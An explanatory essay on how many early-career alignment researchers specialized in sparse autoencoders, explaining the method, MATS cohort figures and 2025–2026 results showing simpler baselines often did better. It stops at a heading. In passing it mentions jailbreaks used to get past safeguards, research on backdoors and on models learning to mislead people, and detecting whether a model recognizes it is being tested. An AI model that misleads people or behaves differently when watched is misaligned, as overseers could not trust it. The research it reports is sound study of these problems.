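# Correlated career bets: what happens when many early-career alignment researchers specialize in one method

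## What is a correlated career bet, and what is a sparse autoencoder?

A correlated career bet occurs when many people's career prospects depend on the same method, so those prospects improve or worsen together. A recent example comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Many people who entered the field in 2023 and 2024 wrote their first papers on one technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is used to examine the inside of AI models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who study the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, reported that a much simpler tool did better than SAEs on a practical task, and they shifted their own effort to other work.

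Suppose that twenty people start in the same year at the same few training programs, and twelve of them choose SAEs for a first paper. Each choice is sensible on its own because the technique is new and their mentors know it well. Then a careful comparison finds that SAEs perform worse than an older method that needs less compute. The twelve papers may all be correct, but employers now value their authors' records less than they did a month earlier, and all twelve people will be applying to the same employers at the same time.

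An alignment method is a technique for making AI systems do what people intend, or for checking whether they do. SAEs are used mainly for checking. They belong to interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behavior, often by examining its internal computations. Exposure is the share of a person's record, skills or reputation, or of a cohort's projects, that depends on one method. The imagined cohort has an exposure of 60 percent. If a member has three papers and two are on SAEs, two thirds of her record is exposed, though her skills may be much less so. A method-specific skill is valuable only while one method stays in use, whereas a transferable skill keeps its value when a researcher changes methods.

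### How a sparse autoencoder works

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. For one piece of text, one layer of a language model produces a long list of activations, one for each neuron in the layer. Interpreting the list one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

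One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network stores it as a direction in the space of activations. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so extra features must overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measurement along one direction then also picks up any overlapping feature that is present. If each feature is rare, overlapping features rarely occur together, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses from the interference.

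Training can produce a mixed neuron even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that is either on or off, in data where exactly one of four features is present at a time and each feature determines the next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model's average prediction error is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron, even though it is harder to interpret. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to train networks with neurons that each respond to one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary trained network.

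An SAE performs that decomposition. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, where each item is a direction in activation space. Write x for the list of activations. The encoder multiplies x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants c, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

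The result f has one entry for each dictionary item, and the entry records how strongly that item is present. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, … in the proportions that f specifies, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The number of items, m, is usually far larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions together so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

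L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every nonzero entry of f. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

An example with two neurons and three dictionary items shows the tradeoff. Let d₁ = (1, 0) stand for French text, d₂ = (0, 1) for legal language and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for cooking, and let b be zero. Cooking activates both neurons, so neither neuron has a single meaning. If a passage produces the activations x = (1.2, 1.7), two different codes describe them well.

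| Code f | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Sum of entries | L when λ = 0.1 | L when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.7, 0): French and legal | (1.2, 1.7) | 0 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| (0, 0, 2): cooking | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.01 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.030 |

With λ at 0.1, the one-item account has the lower loss, so training favors "cooking" over "a French legal text". With λ at 0.01, the two-item account has a slightly lower loss because its reconstruction is exact. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes the same tradeoff at full scale, where a high λ loses information and a low λ leaves too many active features to interpret.

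The penalty also shrinks the entries, because it grows with their size. Along the cooking direction, the entry that fits best is 2.08, but at λ = 0.1 the entry that minimizes error plus penalty is 2.03. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists several designs that choose the active items in some other way. One of them, TopK, keeps a fixed number of entries for each input. A newcomer could write a respectable first paper on a refinement of this kind, and much of what she learned would be method-specific.

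An SAE is trained without labels for its dictionary items. The labels "French" and "cooking" come afterwards, typically when a researcher looks at the texts that activate an item most strongly and proposes a description. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that the dictionary recovers the structure researchers were looking for. Much of the later argument over SAEs is about the difference between meeting the objective and recovering that structure.

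### Why the technique attracted so much hope

In an early demonstration, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 items. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's summary for a wider public, reports that DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements each had their own items. A blinded evaluator rated the items far easier to interpret than the neurons, and artificially switching an item on changed the model's output in a predictable way.

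If this worked for large models, researchers could turn any activation into a short list of named concepts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let them watch a network for a particular feature, change the network's behavior predictably, and show that it used a given property in producing a given answer. This is attractive for safety because nobody would need to guess in advance what a dangerous model might be computing. Smith and colleagues later described the strongest version of the hope, that the dictionary would capture a canonical set of true concepts inside the model.

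Anthropic also wrote that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". An engineering obstacle divides into many moderate-sized tasks that suit newcomers, whereas a scientific one may need a single good idea. Larger dictionaries, more efficient training and better penalties could each be the subject of a paper.

The same work contained reasons for caution. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They had also looked for some time for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. The people who joined in the following year were therefore committing to a method whose success nobody could yet measure directly.

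### The linear probe, an older and simpler tool

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a property from activations. The researcher chooses a property, such as being a harmful request, and collects texts that have it and texts that don't. Training finds a weight for each neuron and a constant, such that the weighted sum of the activations plus the constant is positive for texts with the property and negative for the rest. In the two-neuron case, a probe for cooking might have weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −1.5. It would give the passage above a score of 0.58, so it would classify the passage as being about cooking.

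The procedure requires few resources, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes its limits. Someone has to define the concept precisely and label good data for it, so a probe finds only what people were already looking for. A probe also detects only a correlation, and the network may not use the information it finds. An SAE needs no labels and might find a concept nobody had thought of, but, as with a probe, researchers need further tests to show that the network relies on an item in its dictionary.

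The two tools thus have different purposes, and for a while researchers could study SAEs without comparing them with probes. But both can be used on a downstream task, a practical job on which to compare an interpretability method with other methods. For example, researchers can train one classifier on the SAE's code f and another on the raw activations x, and see which detects harmful requests better. The classifier on raw activations is the baseline, the simpler or standard method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and the SAE versions did not consistently beat the baselines.

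### The usual route into alignment research

People tend to enter the field through a series of short programs. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for people who want a full-time research job, puts introductory courses first. The training organization BlueDot offers two such courses, which take five and six days. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* says that its staff introduce promising participants to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships. The next step is ARENA, a one-month curriculum on how language models work, with hands-on exercises in interpretability. People can attend it in person or work through it alone.

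The next step is a fellowship program, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, usually for a few months. The *Roadmap* advises people to start with part-time, unpaid, online fellowships, where the aim is to get a first strong result. SPAR, the largest of these, accepts roughly 20 percent of people who apply to several projects. Full-time, funded programs are harder to get into. The guide puts the acceptance rate at MATS, a large program based in Berkeley and London, at about 5 percent for summer 2026. Fellows usually go on to a job, or in some cases a doctorate.

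People move up this ladder by publishing papers. According to the *Roadmap*, published work counts for much more than the names of programs on a résumé, and first authorship counts for more than later authorship. Based on anecdotal evidence, it estimates that the median entrant to a full-time fellowship has one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. That estimate may be too high for some programs, since MATS (2026) describes prior experience in machine learning as helpful but not required. Still, researchers often need a first paper to reach the next rung, long before it can get them a job, and its topic is usually the first thing a stranger learns about them.

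A fellowship's schedule favors a narrow topic. In MATS's 12-week summer 2026 program, most fellows settled on a project with their mentor in the early weeks. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their work at a symposium at the end, about six weeks later. MATS uses the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of these milestones to decide who may stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

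A fellow in that position benefits from picking a small question about a tool the mentor already knows. The code exists, the mentor can tell early whether a result is interesting, and the fellow will have something to put on the poster. SAEs suited these conditions because changing the penalty or trying a trained dictionary on a new task could be a complete project. A fellow who set out to compare six methods, or to find out which problem most needed solving, might have had nothing to show by week twelve. MATS does not tell fellows to choose projects this way, and it expects them to become more independent, but its schedule gives them an incentive to do so.

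Some fellows began to narrow their focus earlier. MATS reported that in its winter 2023–24 program, those hoping to work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda first took a month-long remote curriculum ending in a research sprint, which helped decide who advanced. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue their research in an extension after the fellowship, so a topic chosen in the first weeks may occupy someone for more than a year.

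### What a specialist stands to lose

When a method falls out of favor, its specialists' skills, publication records and professional identities may lose some of their value. One of these losses can happen without the others, and some are harder to repair.

Skills are often the least exposed. Some are specific to the method. For example, some dictionary items stop activating during training, and Bricken and colleagues devised a procedure for resetting them. Knowing how to do this well is of little use to an employer who trains no SAEs. But a newcomer working on the same project also learns transferable skills, such as extracting activations from a large model, building a test set free of accidental cues and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Someone who has written only about SAEs may have spent most of her working hours on things that any interpretability team needs.

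A publication record is harder to adjust, because a researcher can only add to it, one paper at a time. How much value it loses when fewer people train SAEs depends on what the papers claim. A paper whose main contribution is a better sparsity penalty will interest fewer people, though it remains evidence that its author can finish a piece of research. A paper that found SAEs inadequate may gain readers. A researcher can therefore work on SAEs without depending on their success, and a count of SAE papers would miss this.

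A researcher's professional identity is the topic colleagues know her for and the one she uses to explain her work to herself. The value of an identity is difficult to measure, but its influence shows in how people write about their own results. Kantamneni and Engels studied SAEs as fellows in Nanda's group at MATS. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing whenever they built a stronger baseline, which was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win". They eventually came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution in its own right. They kept their skills, and the paper appeared at a major machine learning conference. A researcher with three earlier papers in favor of SAEs would have found the same conclusion much harder to reach.

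## How exposed were newcomers to sparse autoencoders?

The best figures on newcomers' exposure come from MATS, but they cover interpretability as a whole and don't separate out SAEs. In the winter of 2023–24, soon after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. The program's own *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52 percent of the talks at the closing symposium featured interpretability research. Interpretability covers much more than SAEs, so the share of talks on SAEs was at most 52 percent and probably much lower.

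### Cohort figures

According to the retrospective, 37 percent of talks featured mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. This branch includes SAEs, but also several older techniques. In a comment under the retrospective, a MATS organizer said that 44 percent of the cohort worked on interpretability, 18 percent on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17 percent on overseeing or controlling AI systems.

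| MATS cohort | Fellows | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Talks featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Fellows' research on any interpretability | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | Planned share of fellows' research on any interpretability | 35% |

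The summer 2023 figure comes from the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. That cohort finished its main research phase on September 1, about a month before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, and the share of mechanistic interpretability nearly doubled in the next cohort. The timing suggests that the new technique drew people in, but a change of mentors could have caused the increase by itself. MATS brought in 16 new mentors that winter, and it chooses mentors first and then fellows to suit them.

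Ten of the 63 fellows worked with Nanda, while the average mentor had about three. He had chosen them from the 30 people in his remote course. Another 14 audited it, knowing they could not continue. The lectures covered SAEs, and a reading group covered *Towards Monosemanticity*. About 44 people therefore studied the technique in one winter, most of whom are not counted in the cohort. The Substack writer agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the technique's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he mentored.

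Newcomers who looked to senior researchers for guidance would have found the same emphasis. In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Its progress update included many small experiments that a newcomer could take on. For example, the team tried Anthropic's new remedy for dictionary items that never activate and found that it worked less well than the older resetting procedure. The team then made the remedy competitive by scaling it to the proportion of inactive items. Nanda (2024) also called SAEs a big focus of recent work in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference talk on the evidence for the technique and its biggest problems.

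MATS's organizers thought the winter cohort had too much mechanistic interpretability and set out to reduce it. For summer 2024, they aimed for 35 percent of fellows' research to be on interpretability of any kind. But MATS also grew to about 90 fellows that summer, so if it met its target, the number of people working on interpretability rose from about 28 to about 32.

Other programs had a different balance. A commenter under the winter retrospective wrote that two thirds of the fellows at ERA, another fellowship program, would work on governance or technical governance. That would leave at most a third for interpretability and all other technical subjects, so a newcomer's chance of getting an SAE project depended heavily on which program accepted her.

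These numbers are small, but the field was also small. MATS put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. Anthropic (2024) estimated perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. If the share of fellows matched the 37 percent share of winter talks, about 23 people in one MATS cohort were preparing for that job market. The market was growing, since Anthropic had hired ten people for its team in 2023 and expected to hire more. But about a third of the positions were at Anthropic, so a change of direction there would have affected a large part of the market at once.

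Nobody appears to have published a count of the MATS fellows who worked on SAEs, or of the people whose whole record depended on them. Such a count would require finding all of each person's papers and reading them to see what they depended on. The number of people whose whole record depended on SAEs could be large relative to the field, because newcomers have short records, and a record of one paper usually depends on SAEs either entirely or not at all. At the end of the winter program, more than 60 percent of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

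### Building, using and testing SAEs

Fellows with SAE projects were exposed to different degrees. Those who designed and trained new SAEs were the most exposed, because their results were improvements to the method itself. Those who used SAEs as one tool for studying something else were less exposed, because their questions could still matter if SAEs fell out of use. Those who tested SAEs against baselines or looked for their failures were usually the least exposed, since a well-made test keeps its value even if SAEs fail it.

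Mudide, Engels and colleagues built the Switch SAE because larger dictionaries take more compute to train. It divides one large dictionary among several smaller "expert" SAEs and routes each set of activations to one of them. With 16 experts of 2,000 items each, the encoder computes 2,000 entries for an input instead of 32,000. For the same training compute, the Switch SAE gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accurate reconstruction than the alternatives they tried.

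*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda, is another example from the MATS summer 2024 research list. TopK fixes the number of active items for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the total for a batch. If the total for two passages is four items, a simple passage can use one and a complicated passage three. The change improved reconstruction in both language models they tested. Almost all of the contribution is specific to sparse autoencoders.

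The same list shows that a cohort's research extended well beyond SAEs, even within interpretability. One paper reverse-engineers small networks trained on a problem from group theory, a branch of mathematics, and turns the explanation into a proof of how accurate the networks are. Others concern backdoors in language models, attempts to get past their safeguards, and whether training on human feedback makes models better at misleading people.

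Can Rager's earlier work illustrates the position of a researcher who uses SAEs. His MATS fellow profile, *Can Rager*, describes two projects on finding circuits, the parts of a network that work together to produce a particular behavior. *Sparse Feature Circuits* builds its circuits out of SAE features, while the other project, on a technique called edge attribution patching, doesn't use SAEs. A researcher who loses confidence in SAEs can keep looking for circuits with other units, such as individual neurons, which Lamsiyah and colleagues list among the alternatives.

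At MATS, Rager moved from using SAEs to testing them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues thought that SAE research lacked good measures of quality, so they adapted a task from *Sparse Feature Circuits* as one. The task starts with a classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when guessing their profession. Someone reads what the relevant SAE features seem to represent and switches off the ones that should not matter. If the SAE has separated the cue from everything else, the classifier stops relying on that cue. Karvonen and Rager's team gave the human's role to a language model, which made it practical to automate the test.

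Karvonen, Rager and a larger group of colleagues then produced SAEBench, scoring more than 200 SAEs of eight designs on eight measures. They found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Neither fellow's record consisted only of SAE papers. According to MATS's *Adam Karvonen*, Karvonen had already done independent interpretability research, including a paper on ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess games.

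Some of the testing was openly critical. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied L0, the average number of dictionary items active for each token, or piece of text. (The French-and-legal code (1.2, 1.7, 0) has two active items, and the cooking code (0, 0, 2) has one.) They found that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which causes them to mix concepts that tend to occur together. Chanin was a MATS fellow and also worked on SAEBench.

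Criticizing a method does not always reduce a researcher's exposure to it. A paper that diagnoses and repairs a method can depend on the method's continued use almost as much as a new design does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, also offered a way to find the right L0, which is useful only to people who train or choose SAEs. By contrast, the comparison with baselines by Kantamneni and colleagues also helps people decide whether to use an SAE at all.

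Several people worked on both building SAEs and evaluating them. Joshua Engels worked on both the Switch SAE and the comparison with baselines. Leask and Bussmann, who had built BatchTopK, later led *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Even Nanda's introductory course included a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. Being part of the SAE cohort is therefore poor evidence that someone believed in the method.

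The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives rough evidence that builders were a minority. It covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, by researchers at every career stage. Of these, 28 (20 percent) have the dictionary's design as their central contribution. At least 64 (46 percent) use or compare existing dictionaries without making the construction of a new one their main contribution. That category combines users and testers, so it doesn't show how many people did each.

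### Did academic interest fall?

The same survey offers the nearest thing to a count of SAE papers by year.

| Studies in the survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against using these numbers to measure growth. They chose studies that fit their questions, and they dated each by its published version, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts toward 2025. Dating studies this way shifts work into later years and could hide a fall in new projects for some time. Still, 66 studies in a little over nine months make a collapse of interest unlikely.

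The survey does not clearly show whether SAEs' share of attention rose or fell, because machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly. If the 2026 studies continued at the same pace, the year would end with about 85, roughly 60 percent more than in 2025. That growth falls between two rates from ICLR (2026), a leading machine learning conference, where submissions rose by 68 percent over the previous year, from 11,603 to 19,525, and accepted papers rose by 45 percent.

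Other evidence also points to continued interest. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference drew more than 600 people, and *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes a successor at the 2026 ICML conference. Its program covers the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to the field. At the same conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues defended SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* as tools for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, while accepting that they may be less effective for acting on known ones. New work, including *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, was still appearing in November 2026.

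For a newcomer from 2023 or 2024, the kind of work matters more than the total. Of the 13 additional studies in the survey's 2026 column, ten are on speech or multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Much of the growth may therefore have come from researchers in neighboring fields trying the technique for the first time. The share of studies on dictionary design fell from 28 percent in 2024 (5 of 18) to 15 percent in 2026 (10 of 66). The early numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are consistent with more people applying SAEs and a smaller proportion trying to build better ones.

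## What did the results of 2025 and 2026 show, and what lost value?

The number of SAE papers kept growing after many researchers had lost confidence in the technique. Much of that loss dates from March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their results in a post that Adrià Garriga-Alonso identifies as the apparent turning point. The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs but still couldn't tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with something useful, so it picked a task on which it thought they might have an edge.

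### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts, including those with a jailbreak, which is text added to get past a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They also made some harmful prompts innocuous without removing the dangerous text, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. A classifier that relied only on dangerous vocabulary would wrongly flag these as harmful.

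They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other collections and contained jailbreaks and rewrites that the training data lacked. For instance, a probe that had learned from word-counting requests had to classify requests to repeat a text in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on every neuron, so it can exploit any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few items from an SAE's dictionary to rely on meaningful concepts, such as violence, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts, but not on familiar ones.

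The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts. Probes that used a single dictionary item could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 items could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on out-of-distribution prompts. The gap was fairly small, but the team had predicted that the dictionary probes would do better.

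One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker results was that they had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations with a chatbot. When the team trained them further on chat data, about half of the gap closed. Another experiment helps explain the rest. The team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals x. If the SAE had kept everything relevant, the two probes would have performed equally well. The probe on x̂ did worse by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the chat training. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

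SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental cues in the data. While looking at which dictionary items best separated the two groups, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. All the questions in their data came from the harmless collection, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. They acknowledge that this slightly favored the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned these cues.

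The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", though SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". It speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but denied that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. The team called the harmful-intent result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. The decision also rested on known flaws in SAEs and on negative results from other groups. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat the baselines.

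### Harder conditions and stronger baselines

Any single task might happen to suit linear probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, with labels for properties as varied as whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. They tested SAE probes under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. At the extremes, a probe had two training examples or half its labels were wrong. They expected a dictionary of readable concepts to help most in these conditions.

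The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve a practitioner's overall results. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that performs best on a validation set, which is data reserved for making that choice, and then measures its performance on separate test data. Under normal conditions, she picks an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average test score is slightly lower than without them. With scarce or unbalanced data, she picks one for up to 40 datasets, but her average still does not improve. Wrong labels and shifted data make the validation set misleading, so for these conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear one. The SAE probe had no average advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data.

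One dictionary item illustrates the problem with shifted data. It responded to the phrase "living room" and identified English texts containing it with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the item did not respond to the French phrase. The item was much narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggested.

Kantamneni and his co-authors also examined an earlier Anthropic report that SAE probes had a slight advantage on a biology-related task. Anthropic had taken the highest value of each dictionary item across a whole text, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only the last token. Copying Anthropic's approach raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The team then made a comparable improvement to the baseline by using a probe that learns which parts of a text to attend to.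 The share fell to 8.7 percent, which meant that more than half of the apparent advantage had depended on a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and Engels had first reported more favorable results in a post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, published after a two-week research sprint at MATS. They later changed the title and added a notice that their results were "substantially more negative". Newcomers who had moved on after the sprint would have had an encouraging SAE result on their records that lost much of its value within months.

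### Steering and unlearning

Researchers also hoped to use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs so that its output moves toward a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model gave each output a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was their harmonic mean:

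S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The formula penalizes a weakness in any one respect. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5, and a single zero makes the total zero.

SAEs scored far below the best methods in this comparison, unlike in the harmful-intent study. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, scored 0.615. SAEs scored 0.165. Difference-in-means, which steers along the line between the average activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, scored 0.239.

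Wu and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions of the dictionary items, and they acknowledge that poor descriptions account for at least part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched items to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each item separately. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, although it still trailed prompting. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on those in *AxBench*, which suggests that some of them were easier. Even so, the study shows that *AxBench* had underestimated what SAEs could do with good labels. However, the new procedure needs labeled data, and doing without labels was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

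Results were similar for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy found that fixing the values of relevant SAE items removed bioweapons knowledge less effectively than baseline methods, according to Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Standard scores and random dictionaries

An SAE could be a poor tool for these tasks and still describe a model's concepts correctly. Researchers had usually relied on standard scores for reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing as evidence that SAEs do describe those concepts correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

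The researchers began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each set of activations had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some of which were much more common than others. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as fairly good reconstruction. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them very common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

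When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK, a refinement of TopK that came out of MATS, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features reasonably closely, although its reconstruction still looked fairly good. The design of an SAE can therefore matter a lot, but reconstruction quality does not reliably show which design is better. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because real features tend to occur together and these artificial ones did not.

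Korznikov and colleagues then ran tests on real models, replacing parts of the SAE with random values. One variant fixed the dictionary directions at random values, another did the same to the encoder, and a third let the directions move during training but kept them close to a random starting point. In the main comparison, the random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Fully trained SAEs should have beaten all three variants easily if these scores measured meaningful learning. A dictionary has tens of thousands of items, so some will match almost any concept by chance.

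These figures do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Most of the closest matches came from the variant whose directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8). That is considerable freedom, because a direction of length 1 can then gain a component of length 0.6 from training. The more restricted variants did clearly worse on some measures. For one SAE design, the fully trained version explained 85 percent of the variation in the activations, against 58 percent for the version with fixed random directions. On factual editing, another design scored 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained and 0.57 to 0.62 with fixed directions.

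The researchers call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A specialist's papers lost value if their main evidence was a high score on one of these measures. Their conclusions may be right, but readers now have less reason to believe them.

### Predicting what a model will do

Explaining a model's behavior is closer to the original purpose of SAEs than classification is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this use in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) with a system called CHIVE. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

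CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI agent then looks for surprising behavior, tries different edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed the output of a short function named randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

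These experiments provide questions with known answers. A second AI agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers counted a claim that the edit would have this effect as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The main test had 1,294 of these claims about Gemma 3.

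Some agents could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. The SAE tool listed and described the 15 most active dictionary items at each chosen point in the conversation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in ordinary prose. All three had been useful in earlier work, but none improved the predictions here. Across the settings that Karvonen and colleagues tried, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result held with agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

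The agents used what the tools gave them, but the helpful cases and the misleading ones canceled out. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both of which an agent could already see in the conversation, but they rarely showed that one caused the other. Among claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link in only 0.6 percent.

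For anyone thinking of leaving SAEs, the failure of the two newer tools matters as much as the failure of SAEs. Adam Karvonen and Subhash Kantamneni, who had both worked on SAEs at MATS, had helped develop the tools they were now testing. A specialist who had switched from SAEs to the next method for reading activations would have got the same negative result a year later.

CHIVE is an indirect test, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of relying on a prediction. Many of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes. Developers more often use these tools for questions they cannot check, such as whether a model privately recognized that it was being tested. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues say the tools can still be valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. But the researchers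 would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on a test with known answers.

### Were the tests fair to SAEs?

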